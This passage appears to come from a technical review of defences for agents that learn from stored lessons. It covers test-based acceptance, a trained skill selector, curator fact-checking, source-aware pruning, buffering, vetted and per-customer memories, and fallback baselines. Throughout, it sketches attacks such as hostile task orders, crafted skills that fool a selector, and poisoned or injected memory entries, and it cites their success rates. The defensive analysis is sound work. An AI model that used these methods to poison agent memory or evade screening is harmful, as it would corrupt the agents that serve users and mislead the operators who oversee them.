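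The individual results are less reliable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Janus raised accuracy from 73.4% to 81.5% when it stored 20 test tasks, but only to 74.9% with 15, 76.9% with 25 and 78.5% with 50. Testing memories on more tasks should give more accurate judgments, so much of this variation is probably chance. Single decisions can also depend on very few tasks. Janus once rejected a correct rule, that the product of three consecutive integers is divisible by 6, because the score fell from 73.3% to 53.3%. With at most 25 test tasks, those percentages must mean 11 and then 8 correct answers out of 15.

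Chen and colleagues tested the effect of task order by shuffling a stream of HumanEval programming problems five times. They report higher accuracy and less variation between orders with Janus, but they show this only in a chart, without numbers. HumanEval also leaves little room for improvement. In the main test, Janus added 0.7 points on HumanEval with one update rule and 2.7 with the other, or about one and three problems out of 114. The shuffling test gives little evidence about hostile orders, because all five orders were random, and none about the cold start, because the scores came from the final memory.

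Janus also has to rerun old tasks and compare the results with correct answers, which is easy for exam questions but not for refunds or flight bookings. On GPQA, it tested 173 updates in a stream of about 240 tasks. Each test can run up to 25 tasks with each of two memories, so testing could add up to 8,650 attempts, or about 36 for every task in the stream.

An attacker who knew the rule could exploit the sample of earlier tasks by starting the stream with a long run of one kind. Early on, the sample would contain only those tasks, so the attacker would largely decide which lessons Janus keeps. When a new kind arrived, Janus would have few examples of it. On GPQA, Janus tested 72% of updates, so usually only one or two tasks had arrived since the last test. A lesson that helped only with the new kind might gain one task but lose two others by chance, and Janus would then reject it. The agent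 would keep attempting the new tasks without the lesson, which would lengthen its cold start.

A customer could try something similar by submitting tasks that no memory can help with, to fill places in the sample. The tasks would have to be varied, because Janus groups similar tasks and picks one from each group. The customer could also try to avoid the test. On HumanEval, Janus accepted 88% of the cheatsheet's updates without testing them, so a series of lessons that each made the memory slightly worse might get through. All of these attacks are untested.

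*EvoGuard* needs no replay during use, because its designers made the measurements before deployment. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EVOGUARD*, studied agents that keep one skill document for each family of tasks, such as heating an object, and rewrite it after every attempt. On ALFWorld, the household benchmark, 42.2% of 1,137 rewrites lowered the success rate and 50.0% raised it. The researchers built a selector to tell the two apart:

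1. They ran the agent on training tasks and collected skills of varying quality, written by a weak model and a stronger one.
2. They measured each skill's success rate on 100 private tasks from its family.
3. They formed 24,000 pairs of skills from the same family whose success rates differed by at least ten points.
4. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the better skill in each pair.

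In use, the selector reads a description of the family and the two documents, labelled A and B. It gives the labels scores z_A and z_B and keeps the document with the higher score. The gap between the scores also gives a probability:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_A − z_B)).

The selector takes 24 milliseconds to make a decision. It chose correctly on 95.0% of new pairs, and on 86.3% when one skill was a rewrite of the other, which is always the case in use. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

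| Benchmark and agent | No skills | Every rewrite accepted | EvoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B and 8B | 36.7 | 45.5 | 56.5 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B | 54.9 | 57.4 | 69.2 |
| ScienceWorld, science experiments | 10.2 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 26.1 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| WebShop, online shopping, Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.2 |

These scores include the cold start, because they count every task from the first and the skills start empty. Each family has its own skill, so mixing families shouldn't affect what the agent learns. An attacker who controls only the task order could still rearrange tasks within a family, but could not change the selector or its private test tasks.

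A customer might have more success, because the selector compares only the two texts and can't detect that a skill came from a hostile task. If the agent keeps failing with that skill, those failures reach the selector only through the wording of the next rewrite. A harmful skill that reads well could stay in place while the selector rejects better ones. An attacker with a copy of the selector could try thousands of wordings offline. This attack hasn't been tested against EvoGuard, but *MemPoison* (2026), a study of backdoors, shows that crafted entries can survive selection in other memory systems by matching what those systems are designed to keep.

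EvoGuard's main drawback is the work it requires before deployment. Measuring each of 2,037 rewrites on 100 tasks takes about 200,000 attempts for ALFWorld alone, and Wang and colleagues trained a separate selector for each benchmark.

### Checking a lesson's truth and source

In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used a second agent, the curator, to check whether lessons are true, which neither Janus nor EvoGuard does. After each task, the curator proposes lessons and checks the doubtful ones with read-only tools, for example by querying a database to see whether two tables really share a column. It then saves, narrows or drops each lesson.

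They tested this on 40 questions about a database whose structure changed without warning after question 20. The agent answered 39% correctly without memory, 70% with ordinary memory and 73% with checked memory. The three-point gain could easily be due to chance. However, the 95% confidence interval shrank from ±16 points to ±5, which corresponds to standard deviations between runs of about 13 and 4 points.

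Each of the five runs used a different shuffled order, so this result suggests that checking lessons may make an agent less sensitive to order. The evidence is thin because, with five runs per method, even a tenfold difference in variance is only borderline significant. Each method was also run only once on each order, so the effect of order can't be separated from chance variation between runs.

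The checks also helped with out-of-date lessons. After the database changed, one ordinary lesson still recommended a table that no longer existed, while a checked lesson gave the table's new name. The checks could therefore make it harder for a dispatcher to exploit old lessons by delaying tasks until after a software update.

Checked memory reduced the agent's cost from $1.99 to $1.68 per run, but these figures exclude the cost of the curator's work. In the test, the curator finished before the next question arrived. In a busy service, tasks might start before the curator finishes, and the agent would then attempt some of them without the newest lessons.

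An attacker could increase the curator's workload with tasks that raise many doubtful claims. A dispatcher could send tasks during an outage, so that the curator confirms a workaround that is useful only during the outage. Someone who controls a web page could falsify both the original lesson and the curator's check of it. Many harmful lessons also concern judgment, which is hard to check. For example, no query would show that the weather rule from *OEP* is excessive. Suresh and colleagues tested none of these cases.

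Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, took a lesson's source into account. Their system, CURATOR, manages memory on devices with little storage, such as robots. It scores each entry m by its net value per byte:

ρ(m) = (V(m) − λH(m)) / b(m).

V(m) is the entry's estimated value. It combines how likely the agent is to retrieve the entry, how much the entry helps, and how much space the system saved by summarizing it. H(m) is the estimated harm, which rises if the entry is too specific or its source is doubtful. The weight λ is normally 1, and b(m) is the entry's size in bytes. CURATOR sorts the entries by score and keeps the best ones until the storage is full.

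The defence reduced storage from 287 to 107 kilobytes with no loss of accuracy and cut the success rate of injected entries from 75% to 0%. Removing the penalty for doubtful sources returned the rate to 75%, because attackers write such entries to look useful. When the attacker made 15 entries appear to come from the agent itself, those entries succeeded 30% of the time.

That last test is the closest to a task-choosing attack, in which the agent actually writes the harmful lesson itself. The rate for such an attack could be higher than 30%, because CURATOR also penalizes text that resembles an injected instruction, and a lesson drawn from a misleading task may not resemble one. Screening can also be much less effective against other attacks. In a benchmark also called *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories steered the answers of ten undefended agents 55% to 67% of the time, and sanitizing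 the memory lowered the rate only to 27%.

A hostile order would contain only genuine tasks, so the penalty for doubtful sources would not help. CURATOR uses a running average of recent requests to estimate how likely the agent is to retrieve an entry. A long run of one kind of task would lower the scores of lessons about other kinds, and CURATOR might delete those lessons to save space. The agent would then have to relearn them. CURATOR also considers how helpful each entry is, so it might resist a hostile order better than the least-recently-used rule would, but this is untested.

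### Holding trajectories in buffers

In the experiments on consolidation, streamed memories lost less of their value when each batch contained only one kind of chore. A system can create such batches itself by holding each new trajectory until enough similar ones have arrived. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LifeMem*, whose memory groups trajectories by workflow. A language model writes three to five general rules for each group. For a new task, the agent retrieves four similar trajectories from the same environment, along with the rules for their groups.

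The researchers built the memory from about 12,500 training tasks in ten environments, including household chores, web searches and database questions. In the grouped order, similar environments came one after another, roughly from easy to hard. In the random order, the tasks were mixed together. In the buffered order, the tasks also arrived at random, but the system held each one in a small buffer for its kind and added them to memory five at a time. The table shows average scores.

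| Agent | No memory | Grouped | Random | Random with buffers | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.84 | 44.13 | 39.63 | 41.64 | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 41.14 | 48.02 | 44.34 | 46.73 | 64.9% |

The last column is the gain from buffering divided by the gap between the grouped and random orders. For GPT-4o-mini, that is 2.01 / 4.50.

Much of the improvement came from ALFWorld, where buffering raised GPT-4o-mini's success from 44.0% to 52.2% and DeepSeek's from 42.5% to 58.2%. Over the other eight test sets, the average gain was only 1.2 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.7 for DeepSeek. On ScienceWorld, both models did slightly worse with buffers. Qiu and colleagues report one score per order, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

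They also collected the trajectories beforehand and tested the agent after it had processed all of them. Their results therefore leave out the main drawback of a buffer, which is that the agent can't use lessons from trajectories still waiting in it.

The invented stream from the cold-start section shows how many tokens buffering could add. It has ten families of ten tasks, and a task takes 200 tokens without an example from its family and 75 with one. If the agent stores examples only after five tasks from a family, it does the first five of each family without an example. The whole stream then uses 13,750 tokens in any order, compared with 8,750 without buffers. If a dispatcher rotates through the families, the agent does the first 50 tasks without examples, instead of the first ten.

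A buffer gives an attacker who controls only the order of tasks less influence over what goes into a batch, but more over when learning starts. With ten buffers of five, the attacker could keep as many as 40 trajectories waiting before any buffer is full. Two untested remedies could shorten the delay. The operator could process incomplete buffers after an hour, though the agent would then learn from smaller batches. Alternatively, the agent could read the waiting trajectories in raw form, which might avoid most of the delay.

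An attacker who chooses tasks could fill a buffer, and so a whole batch, by sending five requests of the same kind in quick succession. *OEP* did the most damage when every case in a batch was hostile. Allowing only one trajectory per account in each batch would make the buffer harder to fill this way, but an attacker could open five accounts. The limit would also slow learning from a genuine customer who sends most of the requests of one kind. Qiu and colleagues tested neither the attack nor the limit.

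### Limiting the effect of a bad memory

Screening and buffers will let some bad lessons through. An operator can also limit how much the agent depends on new lessons, how many users a bad lesson reaches, and how long it stays in use.

An agent could have a shorter cold start if it began with a *vetted memory*, a set of lessons that people have checked in advance. Its initial memory M₀ would then be close to the warmed memory W, so even a hostile task order would cause fewer early failures.

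Qiu and colleagues provide some evidence that stored experience helps from the start. They tested agents on new kinds of task without letting them learn during the test. On 100 fact-checking tasks, their memory raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 40% to 49% and DeepSeek's from 39% to 46%. On 50 airline-service tasks, each model solved three more with the memory, which could be chance. Two other memory methods lowered GPT-4o-mini's airline score from 32% to 26%, so the form of the memory matters.

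A good starting memory needs protection from later updates, because repeated rewriting by a weaker model undid most of the benefit of GPT-5.4's lessons in the consolidation experiments. The operator could make the vetted lessons read-only and store new ones separately. Writing and checking the vetted lessons takes work, and the agent adapts more slowly when one of them goes out of date.

Giving each customer a separate memory would keep one customer's tasks from affecting another's agent. An attacker who can only reorder tasks would then gain nothing by changing whose tasks come first, although the order of each customer's own tasks would still matter.

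Giving each customer a separate memory means that every customer goes through a cold start. If ten customers each send one task from each of the ten families in the invented stream, the agent uses 8,750 tokens in total with a shared memory. With separate memories it uses 20,000, the same as without memory, because no customer repeats a family. Real customers repeat themselves more, but they would still lose the benefit of sharing, which was large in StreamBench. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds more generally that policies that store and retrieve more experience improve performance but also create more openings for poisoned memories.

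Sharing only screened lessons is a possible compromise. Wu and colleagues tested it with robots that exchanged lessons over a wireless link. With a check on each entry's source, injected entries from another machine succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with 62% to 64% without it. Sending only valuable lessons also cut traffic by two-thirds without lowering task quality. For customer accounts, an operator could share a lesson only after several customers had produced it. This rule is untested. It would delay rare but useful lessons, and an attacker with several accounts might get around it.

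Falling back to no memory makes sense because even screened lessons can do harm. With EvoGuard, a Qwen3-32B agent solved 33.3% of heating chores in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 50.7% without skills. EvoGuard starts from an empty skill but never returns to it after accepting a rewrite. In LifeMem, DeepSeek solved 93.8% of simple browser tasks without memory and 64.6% with it.

Using memory only on the LifeMem test sets where it helped would have raised DeepSeek's average from 48.0 to 51.8. This 3.8-point gain is larger than the 2.4 points from buffering, but it is a best case because it requires knowing the results in advance.

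In real use, the operator would have to keep running some tasks without memory to measure the baseline. Suppose memory lowers the success rate from 50% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs nearly 400 tasks with memory and as many without. If only one task in ten runs without memory, the total rises to about 2,200. A fallback could therefore stop lasting damage, but it would usually act too late to prevent the extra failures during the cold start. When memory is helping, continuing to run some tasks without it also lowers the overall success rate.

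The choice of baseline matters even more if someone controls the task order. The WebArena re-test showed that an agent's success rate can fall along a stream simply because the tasks get harder. If an operator compared recent results with a fixed target, a dispatcher could send a run of hard tasks and cause the operator to switch off a good memory. Choosing at random which tasks run without memory would prevent this, because the runs with and without memory would then have the same mix of tasks.
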